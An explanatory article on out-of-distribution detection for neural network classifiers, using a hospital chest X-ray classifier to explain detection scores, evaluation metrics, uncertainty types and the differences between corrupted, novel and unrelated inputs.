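# Telling apart corrupted, unrelated and novel inputs to machine learning classifiers

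## When should a classifier's answer not be trusted, and how is a detector of such cases judged?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, for example photographs by kind of animal, emails as spam or not spam, and chest X-rays by disease. Most classifiers of images and text are now neural networks, which learn to sort from labelled examples. In use, a classifier also receives inputs unlike those examples, and it still returns an answer. Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that studies how to catch such inputs before anyone acts on the answer. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one, although researchers disagree about which differences count.

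### What a classifier learns, and what its accuracy covers

Take a hospital's chest X-ray classifier with three classes: pneumonia, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and no finding. The network passes each image through a series of layers. The numbers it computes in the inner layers, usually the last before the output, are its features, often a few hundred values that summarise the image. From the features the network computes one logit per class, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

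p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the correct label on labelled X-rays. The network learns features that help separate pneumonia, effusion and healthy lungs, but nothing in training favours features that would separate a chest X-ray from anything else.

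Engineers measure a classifier's accuracy by keeping some labelled X-rays out of training and counting the share it gets right. That share estimates its accuracy on further X-rays from the same source, but not on any others. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) treats this limit as the boundary of a diagnostic system's expertise, beyond which a safe system should withhold its diagnosis.

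How much a classifier's performance drops on data from a new source varies considerably. *NeuroPlast*, a study of medical image classifiers, reports a pneumonia classifier that scored 97.9% on the collection of children's X-rays from Guangzhou that supplied its training data, but 79.5% on X-rays from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still caught 99.4% of the pneumonia cases in the second set, but correctly identified only 59.4% of the normal images. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, five models lost only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points on outside collections, on a measure of how well they rank images with a finding above images without it. A systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found some drop in all six studies it compared. A hospital cannot tell from a classifier's accuracy on data from the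 original source how large the drop will be on its own images.

Softmax probabilities must sum to one, so a classifier divides all of the probability among the known classes even when an input belongs to none of them. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes softmax confidence as a relative score, which measures which known class fits best but not whether it fits well. This approach relies on the closed-set assumption, which *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) defines as the assumption that the training data include every relevant label. The assumption fails, for example, when a face recognition system is given an image of someone who is not in its training data.

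A classifier that must choose one of its known classes can be confident even when none of them fits. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, trained a classifier on ten kinds of Baltic plankton and then tested it on other organisms, bubbles and fibres. Its average confidence on these was 0.71, and for 28.0% of them its confidence was above 0.90.

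Some medical classifiers avoid the sum-to-one rule by giving each disease its own yes-or-no output, so the network can in principle output no for every disease. Even so, *A knee cannot have lung disease* (Wollek, Willem and colleagues, 2022) shows a chest X-ray classifier of this type that labels an X-ray of a knee as lung disease.

A classifier's answer is suspect for three kinds of input, and Cao and colleagues describe much the same three for medical images. A corrupted input belongs to a known class but was degraded during recording, preparation or transmission, like a blurred X-ray of a patient with pneumonia. An unrelated input has nothing to do with the task, like a photograph of a cat. A novel related input is valid and comes from the same process as the training data, but is of a kind not found in that data, like a clean X-ray showing a disease outside the classifier's three classes.

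### Scores and thresholds

A detector computes a single number for each input, the detection score, and compares it with a threshold. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the rule as follows, with o(x) for the score of input x and τ for the threshold:

flag x if o(x) ≥ τ, otherwise accept it

Here a larger score means a more suspicious input. Many papers use the opposite sign, which only reverses the direction of the comparison. In the hospital, an accepted X-ray would go through with the classifier's answer attached, while a flagged one might go to a radiologist.

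Engineers usually choose the threshold τ from ID data alone. They score a set of ordinary X-rays and set τ so that most of them, typically 95%, pass. At 95%, about one ordinary X-ray in twenty will raise a false alarm. Choosing τ this way doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of OOD inputs, because none were used to set it.

The simplest of the standard scores is one minus the maximum softmax probability:

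o(x) = 1 − max_k p_k

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this score as a baseline for others to beat. They used it to detect both OOD inputs and mistakes on ordinary inputs. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". In one experiment, they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%, far too high for inputs that contain no digit. But real digits tended to score higher, so comparing scores still separated most of the noise from most of the digits.

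The range available for such comparisons can be narrow. *ADS-C* (2026) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has a median top probability above 0.99999 on ordinary inputs. At least half of those inputs therefore score within 0.00001 of the maximum.

The energy score works on the logits before softmax rescales them:

o(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

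The logarithm on the right, without the minus sign, is the log-sum-exp of the logits, a smoothed version of the largest logit. It exceeds the largest logit by at most log K (*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021), which is about 1.10 for three classes. The energy score is therefore high, and the input suspicious, when no class has a large logit.

Two images can have the same top softmax probability but different energies. Suppose a classifier gives one image the logits (4, 1, 0) for pneumonia, effusion and no finding, and gives another (8, 5, 4). For the first image, the exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 58.32. The top probability is 54.60 / 58.32, or about 0.94, and the log-sum-exp is log 58.32, or about 4.07. The second image's logits are each 4 higher, which multiplies every exponential by the same factor. That factor cancels in the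 division, so the top probability is again about 0.94, but the log-sum-exp rises by exactly 4, to about 8.07. A detector that uses the top softmax probability will therefore flag both images or accept both, whatever its threshold. Energy is the negative of the log-sum-exp, so a detector that flags energies above −6 flags the first image, at −4.07, and accepts the second, at −8.07.

Real networks can give two inputs nearly the same top probability but different log-sum-exp values. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares a CIFAR-10 photograph with a picture of a house number, using a network trained on CIFAR-10. The photograph had a top probability of 1.0 and a log-sum-exp of 11.19, while the house number had 0.99 and 7.11.

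Liu and colleagues attribute the higher value for familiar inputs to training, which pushes up the logit of the correct class and pushes down the others, so that training images end up with one logit far above the rest. Training tends to produce this higher value but does not guarantee it. The training objective depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same when all the logits rise or fall by the same amount, so it does not fix the general level of the logits that the energy score relies on.

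Two other scores leave the logits aside and measure distance among the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the features of the training examples in each class and compute how far a new input lies from the nearest of these class means. They use the Mahalanobis distance, here in squared form:

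o(x) = min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

In this formula, f is the input's features and μ_c is the mean of class c. S is a covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that measures how widely training features scatter around their class means in each direction. Dividing by the scatter makes a deviation count for more in directions where the features usually vary little. If the features have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another, uncorrelated direction, a step of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first and 0.25 in the second.

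The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a roughly bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test of this assumption on a network's features, and the features failed it. Their own score makes no assumption about shape. It scales every feature vector to length one, giving u = f / ‖f‖, and takes the distance from the input to its k-th nearest training example:

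o(x) = ‖u − u₍k₎‖

Here u₍k₎ is the scaled feature vector of that k-th neighbour, with k = 50 on CIFAR-10. When k is well above 1, a single odd training image cannot make the inputs near it count as familiar. The drawback is that the detector has to store the features of the training set and search them for every input.

### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor way to compare detectors. If one input in a hundred is out-of-distribution (OOD), a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of in-distribution (ID) inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The other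 common measure, FPR@95, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Both are easy to compute by hand. Suppose a detector gives eighteen of twenty ordinary X-rays scores below 0.20, and gives the other two 0.30 and 0.60. It gives five OOD inputs, A to E, the scores in the table. To accept 95% of the ordinary X-rays, which is nineteen of the twenty, the threshold must be just above 0.30, say 0.31.

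| OOD input | Score | Ordinary X-rays with a lower score (of 20) | Outcome at threshold 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 18 | accepted |
| B | 0.40 | 19 | flagged |
| C | 0.50 | 19 | flagged |
| D | 0.70 | 20 | flagged |
| E | 0.90 | 20 | flagged |

Pairing each of the 20 ordinary X-rays with each of the 5 OOD inputs gives 100 pairs. The OOD input has the higher score in 18 + 19 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 96 of them, so the AUROC is 0.96. The threshold that accepts 19 of the 20 ordinary X-rays also accepts one of the five OOD inputs, so FPR@95 is 20%.

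If the ordinary X-ray that scored 0.30 scored 0.55 instead, the AUROC would fall only from 0.96 to 0.94. But FPR@95 would triple to 60%, because the threshold would have to rise above 0.55 to keep accepting nineteen X-rays, and A, B and C would then be accepted too. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while FPR@95 uses only one. That threshold can depend on a few ordinary inputs with unusually high scores, so FPR@95 is unstable on small test sets.

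AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, which limits how much calibration can help a detector. Calibration adjusts a classifier's confidence so that, for instance, its answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) observe in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* that the usual techniques preserve the ranking of the scores. When they do, the probability estimates improve but the AUROC does not change.

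Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of flags that are false alarms does. If the hospital runs the detector from the table, with its FPR@95 of 20%, on 1,000 images a day, ten of them OOD, the detector catches eight of the ten and also flags about fifty of the 990 ordinary X-rays. Roughly six flags in seven are then false alarms.

An average over all OOD inputs can also hide a detector's failures on the most dangerous ones. Chen, Xiao and Fang tested a softmax detector on photographs of birds. It accepted 16.3% of those from unknown species, but 44.2% of the unknown birds that the classifier had labelled with at least 0.9 confidence.

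Definitions also vary between papers, so readers should check them before comparing results. Lee and colleagues report the share of OOD inputs caught when the threshold accepts 95% of known inputs, which is one minus FPR@95. The plankton study instead sets its threshold to catch 95% of the unknown images, and its false positives are known plankton that the detector rejects.

### Doubt about the class and doubt about membership

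A classifier's probabilities express uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to, whereas a detector has to decide whether the input belongs to any known class at all. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that scores computed from the logits treat the first kind of uncertainty as if it were the second. For example, a chest X-ray with faint signs of both pneumonia and effusion may get a probability of 0.5 for each, although it is an ordinary chest X-ray. An X-ray of a disease the classifier was not trained on may get 0.98 for pneumonia if the disease casts a similar shadow.

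Li and colleagues looked in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for ordinary images whose class is doubtful. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes. Networks trained on ImageNet were much less certain about these pictures than about the rest, and logit-based scores achieved an AUROC of only about 0.6 in separating them from images that belong to none of the classes.

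Statisticians divide uncertainty differently, into aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the thing itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which is the observer's ignorance. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the usual working definitions for classifiers. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noisy labels or overlapping classes and remains however many examples of the same kind are added. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the process that generates the data, and it should shrink as examples accumulate. The boundary between the two depends on the model in use. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is pure chance until someone measures the coin's exact motion.

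A common way to put numbers on the two is to train several networks on the same data and compare their answers. The measure is entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two classes:

entropy of the average answer = average entropy of the single answers + disagreement

The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the average entropy counts as aleatoric, and the disagreement, formally the mutual information between the label and the choice of network, counts as epistemic. Suppose two networks both assign an X-ray a 50% probability of pneumonia and 50% of no finding. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric. If instead one network is certain of pneumonia and the other is certain of no finding, their average is still 50–50 and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

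*Position* (2025), a critical review of the whole division, questions that reading. It considers a case where only two models remain plausible, and they confidently contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between models, but close to its minimum if it is defined by how many models remain plausible.

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about an input's label, not about whether the input is in-distribution (ID), even though it should be highest where a network has had no training data. With unlimited ID data, they argue, only one setting of the network's weights would remain credible, so epistemic uncertainty would vanish for every input, including out-of-distribution (OOD) ones such as photographs of cats. When they gave a small Bayesian classifier more and more training data, its OOD detection did get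 worse, approaching that of a single ordinary network.

The argument assumes that ID data determine the network completely, which may not be true. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some disagreement of this kind remains however much data is collected from the distribution the model works in, although a single observation from another source would remove it. Networks that agree on every chest X-ray could therefore still disagree about the cat. But their training does not ensure that they will, and if they agree, their epistemic uncertainty is as low for the cat as for a clear case of pneumonia.

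## How do the three kinds of untrustworthy input differ?

The blurred X-ray, the photograph of a cat and the clean X-ray of an untaught disease can all lead the hospital's classifier to a wrong answer, but they come about in different ways. An ordinary X-ray image comes about in two steps: a patient arrives with a healthy or diseased chest, and a machine then records it. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe this process with three variables. Y is the disease, Z is the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and X is the image, an imperfect measurement of Z. If the disease shapes the anatomy and the anatomy shapes the image, the probability of any combination is

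P(Y, Z, X) = P(Y) × P(Z | Y) × P(X | Z)

Here P(Y) is how common each disease is among the patients, P(Z | Y) is how a disease appears in the body, and P(X | Z) is how the imaging machine turns a body into an image.

For a corrupted input, P(X | Z) has changed. For example, a patient's lungs might look as they usually do in pneumonia, but the patient moved during the exposure, which blurred the image. For a novel related input, the image quality is unchanged and only the class is new. The same machine might take a sharp image of a patient from the same hospital who has a collapsed lung, which is not among the classifier's three classes. For an unrelated input, such as the photograph of a cat, none of the three terms applies, because there was no patient, disease or X-ray machine.

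A standard correction for changes in P(Y) doesn't work for a new disease, even though its appearance could be seen as an extreme change in P(Y), from zero to something above zero. Castro and colleagues describe this correction, which weights each training example by the new frequency of its class divided by the old one. If pneumonia rises from 10% of patients to 20%, each pneumonia X-ray counts double. For collapsed lungs the old frequency is zero, so the weight is undefined, and there are no training examples to apply it to.

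### How published classifications divide them

Cao and colleagues derived three categories, which they call use-cases, by listing the mistakes and biases that can arise at different stages of collecting medical images. One covers inputs unrelated to the task, another incorrectly prepared inputs, and the last inputs missing from the training data because of selection bias. These correspond to unrelated, corrupted and novel related inputs, although Cao and colleagues define some of them broadly. Incorrectly prepared inputs include images with the wrong file format or the wrong view of the chest, as well as blurred ones. Unrelated inputs include wrist X-rays, which may come from the same machine as the chest X-rays and differ only in the body part.

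Selection bias can explain why some related inputs are novel. Castro and colleagues distinguish changes in how data arise from changes in how people gather them, and selection bias is the second kind. For example, patients with collapsed lungs may have been coming to the hospital all along, while the engineers left their X-rays out of the training set. Cao and colleagues built their test this way. They took a collection with labels for fourteen findings, trained on ten, and held back enlarged hearts, nodules, masses and collapsed lungs. Selection bias does not explain every case, because a disease that did not exist when the hospital collected its data is also novel.

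Outside medicine, researchers more often speak of covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the correct labels stay the same, and semantic shift, where inputs come from classes missing from the classifier's training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) counts both changes of style and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer, as covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, with a separate detector for each. For example, a driving system needs one detector for nightfall, when familiar objects become harder to recognise, and another for bicycles if its training data included none.

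The formal definition of covariate shift is stricter than the informal one. It requires P(X) to change while P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. Corruption can break that condition even though no patient's disease changes. Suppose half of the patients have pneumonia, and a good machine shows a shadow in 90% of them and in 10% of the healthy patients. Then 10% of the images without a shadow come from patients with pneumonia. If a faulty machine loses faint shadows, so that only 50% of the pneumonia patients show one, that figure rises to 36%. P(Y | X) has therefore changed for images without a shadow, unless they also carry some visible sign of the fault. Perhaps for this reason, Castro and colleagues associate covariate shift with a change in the patients and call a change of scanner acquisition shift.

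Another common division is between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near-OOD collections as those with only a semantic shift, and far-OOD collections as those that also have a large covariate shift. Corrupted inputs are neither, because *COOkeD* treats known classes with a changed appearance as ID, reasoning that the classifier ought to handle them. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical benchmarks, matches the categories of Cao and colleagues to this scheme. Incorrectly prepared images become "covariate-shifted ID", unseen conditions become near-OOD, and unrelated images become far-OOD.

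In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) object that "near" and "far" place inputs on a single scale of how hard they are to detect, without showing how they differ from the training data. They use two dimensions instead, style and meaning. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the images in CIFAR-10-C differ only in style, because they show the same classes with noise and other damage. CIFAR-100 differs only in meaning, because it has similar photographs of other classes. SVHN, a collection of house numbers, differs in both.

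| | Corrupted input | Novel related input | Unrelated input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital example | blurred X-ray of pneumonia | sharp X-ray of a collapsed lung | photograph of a cat |
| What has changed | the recording | the class | the subject, and usually the recording |
| Cao and colleagues | incorrectly prepared | unseen through selection bias | unrelated to the task |
| Type of shift | covariate | semantic | both |
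| *COOkeD* | counts as ID | near-OOD | far-OOD |
| Tian and colleagues, for CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |

*Are All Outliers Alike?* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) sorts inputs by where they land among a network's features instead of by how they came about, so its five types do not fit into this table. An input can lie far from all the training data. It can lie within the overall spread of the data but away from every class. It can lie between two classes, where the network cannot decide. It can also lie beyond its nearest class in a direction where that class varies a lot, or slightly off to the side in a direction where the class hardly varies.

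Kaur and colleagues show that how well a detector works depends on where the outliers lie. They trained a small network on two crescent-shaped classes of points and added three clusters of outliers. One was far from all the training data, one was away from each class but within the overall spread, and one was between the classes. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary points, the top softmax probability caught 60.91% of the outliers but missed the distant cluster. A Mahalanobis distance that treated all the training data as a single group caught 39.09% but missed the other two clusters. A combination of four scores caught 99.55%.

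Inputs with the same origin can fall into different types. Kaur and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network photographs from four CIFAR-100 classes (sea, road, bee and butterfly), all of them novel related inputs. Of the four photographs they show, two landed far from every class, one landed between cat and frog, and one landed between airplane and automobile. An input's position among the features is therefore not enough to tell what went wrong in producing it.

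### Outliers and the word "mechanism"

Hawkins (1980), in *Identification of Outliers*, defines an outlier as an observation that deviates so much from the others that it arouses suspicion that it was "generated by a different mechanism". This is still a standard definition in statistics. He adds that large gaps typically separate outliers from the rest of the sample.

The cat fits this definition easily, and so does a badly blurred X-ray, because something went wrong when it was recorded. The X-ray of the collapsed lung fits poorly because the same hospital and machine produced it, and it may not deviate much, since a small collapse changes only part of the image.

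The collapsed lung differs from the classifier's ordinary inputs in being missing from the engineers' list, and the image does not show this. One could argue that it also differs because a different disease is a different mechanism. Olteanu, Rossi and Yger (2023) report in *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* that Hawkins recognised two sources of outliers: extreme values from a single distribution, and values from a second distribution that contaminates the main one. Patients with collapsed lungs could be such a second distribution, but by the same reasoning pneumonia and effusion are also separate mechanisms, so the classifier's ordinary inputs already come from several.

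An outlier in Hawkins's sense can also come from the training distribution, which makes it ID. For example, a patient whose pneumonia looks very unusual may produce an image far from most of the training data, even though pneumonia is on the list of diseases. An OOD input, in turn, need not be an outlier.

Readers also need to check what an author means by "mechanism". *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for P(Y | X), the rule that links an image to its label. A new scanner ordinarily leaves this rule unchanged, but in the two-step picture the scanner is part of the mechanism, so the mechanism has changed. Conversely, if doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis, the mechanism in the paper's sense changes, even though the patients, the scanner and the images stay the same.

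The names of the shifts are not settled either. Abdelsamea and colleagues call a change in diagnostic criteria "concept shift", but Tian and colleagues use that term for new classes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines semantic shift as a changed relationship between inputs and labels. That definition would also cover the changed diagnostic criteria, even though they introduce no new class.

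### Borders that are a matter of degree

Severe enough blur removes every trace of the class. In the example of the faulty machine, the share of pneumonia among clear-looking images rose from 10% to 36%. If the machine lost every shadow, the share would reach 50%, the same as among all the patients, and the image would carry no information about the disease. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) uses "anomalies" for failures so severe that the image loses its meaning, such as a completely black picture, and reserves "noise" for milder deterioration. A black X-ray of a patient with pneumonia is a corrupted input because of how it was produced. But a machine with nobody in front of it could produce an identical image, so no detector could tell the two apart from the image alone.

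Severe corruption can change the label if a person assigns it by reading the image. Castro and colleagues distinguish such labels from those that record the disease itself, such as a laboratory result. Blurring an X-ray cannot affect the laboratory result, but it may lead a radiologist to write "no finding".

Novelty also has degrees. To test detectors on gradually increasing novelty, Tian and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into ten groups by how close its class names are in meaning to those of CIFAR-10. Some inputs lie on the border between a new class and a new variety of an old one. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, give the example of a vehicle with a large bullbar or a trailer, which belongs to a known class but has features absent from the training data. The smallest degree of novelty may be that in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution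 Detection?* (2025), which proposes "adjacent" OOD tests for cases where known and unknown inputs overlap as much as possible. For a classifier of facial expressions, the two inputs might show the same face with different expressions.

Inputs labelled as unrelated can also resemble the familiar data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) examined four image collections long used as far-OOD tests for ImageNet. It compared each image with its closest match among 25,000 ImageNet photographs, and set a similarity threshold that 95% of other ImageNet photographs passed. Between 93.7% and 99.3% of the supposedly distant images also passed. One photograph, of an igloo, was in both ImageNet and one of the four collections. The similarity scores came from a single image model, so another measure might separate the collections better, but a collection's "far" label clearly doesn't guarantee that every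 image in it is unlike ImageNet.

A known disease at a new hospital is the most important case in practice, and it usually involves several changes at once. Castro and colleagues describe a brain tumour model trained on high-resolution scans of mostly older patients, then used with weaker scanners and patients of other ages, so that both the image quality and the brains themselves differ. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) includes a similar real case in its benchmark, a set of 60 brain scans from centres in sub-Saharan Africa. These scans tend to be of lower quality, and they tend to show more advanced disease because doctors diagnosed the patients late.

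Researchers disagree about whether to call covariate-shifted inputs OOD. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) counts them as ID because a good classifier should generalise to them, and *COOkeD* also counts them as ID. Cao and colleagues classify a changed acquisition protocol as incorrect preparation, which should be rejected. Gutbrod and colleagues keep the label "covariate-shifted ID" but argue that in medicine a detector should be able to separate these images from ordinary ones, because training data are often too scarce to make a classifier robust.

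Gutbrod and colleagues also show where the ID label stops being plausible. They trained an Alzheimer's classifier on one type of MRI scan. They count a second type of MRI scan as covariate-shifted ID, but CT scans of people in the same study as near-OOD. The people and their diagnoses are the same, but brain shrinkage, which matters for the diagnosis, is harder to see on CT. They move a collection into near-OOD when its differences are large enough to make unreliable answers likely. This rule is sensible for a hospital, although it makes the border between covariate-shifted ID and near-OOD depend on the classifier's expected performance as well as on the origin of the image.

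### Borders that depend on the task

Whether an input is incorrectly prepared depends on the model. Cao and colleagues classify even a sharp, correctly exposed side-view X-ray as incorrectly prepared when the model is meant for frontal views. In their second evaluation, they trained on side views instead, so frontal views became the incorrectly prepared inputs. Neither view would be incorrectly prepared for a model meant for both. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) argue in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that a shift should count only if it affects a factor that matters to the task. A familiar object in front of a new background is an ordinary input for an object classifier but may be OOD for a scene classifier.

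A child's X-ray given to a model for adults fits none of the three kinds well. Cao and colleagues count it as incorrect preparation, but the machine recorded the child accurately. If the child has pneumonia, the class is not new either. The anatomy differs, so Hong and colleagues list the cohort, the group of patients, as a factor separate from image quality and class. They treat a child's X-ray as OOD for adult X-rays, and an X-ray with an artificial implant as OOD for X-rays without one.

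In the two-step picture, such an input is valid but comes from a kind of patient absent from the training data, so it is closer to a novel related input than to a corrupted one, even though its disease is on the list. Castro and colleagues call this kind of change population shift, and note that a model can work on a new population only if its training data cover the variation there. A hospital can partly settle the matter by stating which patients the classifier is for. The pneumonia classifier from Guangzhou was trained on children's X-rays, so for that model an adult would be the unfamiliar patient.

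How a classifier handles an X-ray that shows both pneumonia and effusion depends on the form of its output. With softmax probabilities, the image may fall between the classes, in the region that Kaur and colleagues associate with doubt about the label. With a yes-or-no output for each disease, it would be a routine case with two positive answers. A benchmark's training data can also make a combination unusual. For one benchmark, Gutbrod and colleagues trained a classifier on frames from gallbladder operations with at most one surgical instrument, while two of the near-OOD collections include frames with several. Those frames also come from other operations and show other instruments, so a detector that flags them may be responding to any of these differences.

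### Inputs of two kinds at once

A blurred X-ray of a collapsed lung is both corrupted and novel. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* uses a two-axis scheme that can describe it as a shift along each axis, whereas a scheme that allows only one label must omit either the corruption or the novelty. Even a large shift along both axes does not make the X-ray an unrelated input, because it still shows a patient's chest and it makes sense to ask which disease the patient has, which would make no sense for a photograph of a cat.

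Such mixtures are common. The cancer images that Gutbrod and colleagues use as near-OOD come from other tumour types, and in most cases also from other scanners or staining methods. Tian and colleagues acknowledge on their project page, *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Calibration*, that covariate and concept shift almost always occur together in images, because noise also makes the class more ambiguous. Blur can also hide the feature that makes an input novel. In a chest X-ray, it may erase the thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung, so that the image looks like a slightly blurred X-ray of a healthy chest.

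## What gives away a corrupted input, and does it always need to be flagged?

Corruption usually changes simple measurements of an image's pixels, such as how much neighbouring pixels differ, whatever the image shows. Suppose the squared difference between neighbours averages 8 in an ordinary chest X-ray, in squared grey levels. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 grey levels, independent from pixel to pixel, adds 2 × 3² = 18 and raises the average to 26. Halving the contrast halves every difference, which quarters the squared differences and lowers their average to 2. Blur also lowers the average, but it mostly preserves the large-scale difference between dark lungs and bright heart, which lower contrast reduces.

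JPEG compression discards fine detail separately in each block of 8 by 8 pixels, which can leave faint steps at the edges of the blocks. Occlusion replaces only one part of an image, so if a metal object hides a corner of an X-ray, an average over the whole image may barely change.

*AegisBench* (2026), a test of systems that look for people in aerial rescue photographs, pairs each of its nine corruptions with a measurement of this kind. For eight of them, the average measurement changed steadily as the corruption grew more severe, although the measurement for a single image can move the other way. Clean images also differ from one another, so a sharp X-ray with little fine structure may give the same reading as a blurred one with more.

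A network's early layers respond mainly to edges and fine texture, which noise and blur alter directly. *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (2024) describes how each layer then passes its altered output to the next, until the logits change too. The change does not necessarily fade along the way. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) finds that robust features become scarcer with depth, so later layers are more sensitive to structured corruptions.

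The effect of corruption on confidence depends on where it moves the input's features. Confidence falls if they move away from every class, but the classifier can be confidently wrong if they move towards a wrong class. *COD10K-C* (2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy in models that find camouflaged animals. In the model with the smallest gap on clean images, corruption raised this gap from 0.024 to 0.039.

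### The standard corruption tests

Most experiments use test sets that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, such as CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. These apply 15 types of corruption, which *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) lists in four groups: noise, blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital distortions such as JPEG compression. Some studies add four more types. Each type comes in five severities, and researchers usually report an average over the types. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also uses a later version, which adds depth information to make the corruptions look more realistic. None of the 15 types puts a solid object in front of the subject, so researchers can learn little about occlusion from these results.

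The average covers very different conditions. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026), a standard ImageNet network misclassified 24.7% of images under the mildest brightness change and 93.0% under the most severe impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. Detectors are often tested at severity 5, but *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out that level because the corruption often hides the object completely.

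Severity numbers are not comparable across types of corruption. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compared 19 ImageNet-C-style corruptions with 24 distortions from research on image quality and 16 failures of real cameras and systems. The same severity number could mean very different amounts of distortion, and the real failures affected object detectors differently from the synthetic ones.

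Whether these images are OOD depends on the training data. Zimmermann (2025) points out in *LAION-C* that large web image collections already contain blur and JPEG artefacts. A model may therefore score highly on ImageNet-C because it handles unfamiliar corruption well, or only because it was trained on images with the same corruption. *LAION-C* uses six new distortions to distinguish between these two explanations.

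### Why mild corruption is hard to detect

Suppose the hospital's classifier gives a sharp X-ray the logits (8, 1, 0) for pneumonia, effusion and no finding, so the probability of pneumonia is 0.999. If slight blur lowers the first logit to 6, the probability is still 0.991, and the logit would have to fall to about 1.3 for the probability to reach 0.5. The pneumonia logit can easily differ by more than two between ordinary X-rays, so a detector cannot distinguish a score lowered by blur from one lowered by a less typical patient.

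Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò (2026), in *GEM-FI*, measured how well uncertainty scores separate clean CIFAR-10 images from corrupted ones, averaged over 19 types of corruption. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, on which guessing scores 50 if half the images are corrupted. At severity 2, seven methods scored between 57.5 and 63.2. Scores for earlier methods in the comparison included 54.8 and 56.3 at severity 1, and 70.2 and 74.6 at severity 5. Mohammed and colleagues attribute the low scores at mild severities to the network still having enough evidence of the class to remain confident, much as in the example.

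Their own model scored 59.4 on corruption of severity 2 but 90.3 on photographs from CIFAR-100, whose classes are new to it. Mild corruption was much harder to detect than a new class, but it also does less harm, because the classifier may still label a slightly blurred dog correctly, while any label it gives to an image from an unknown class will be wrong.

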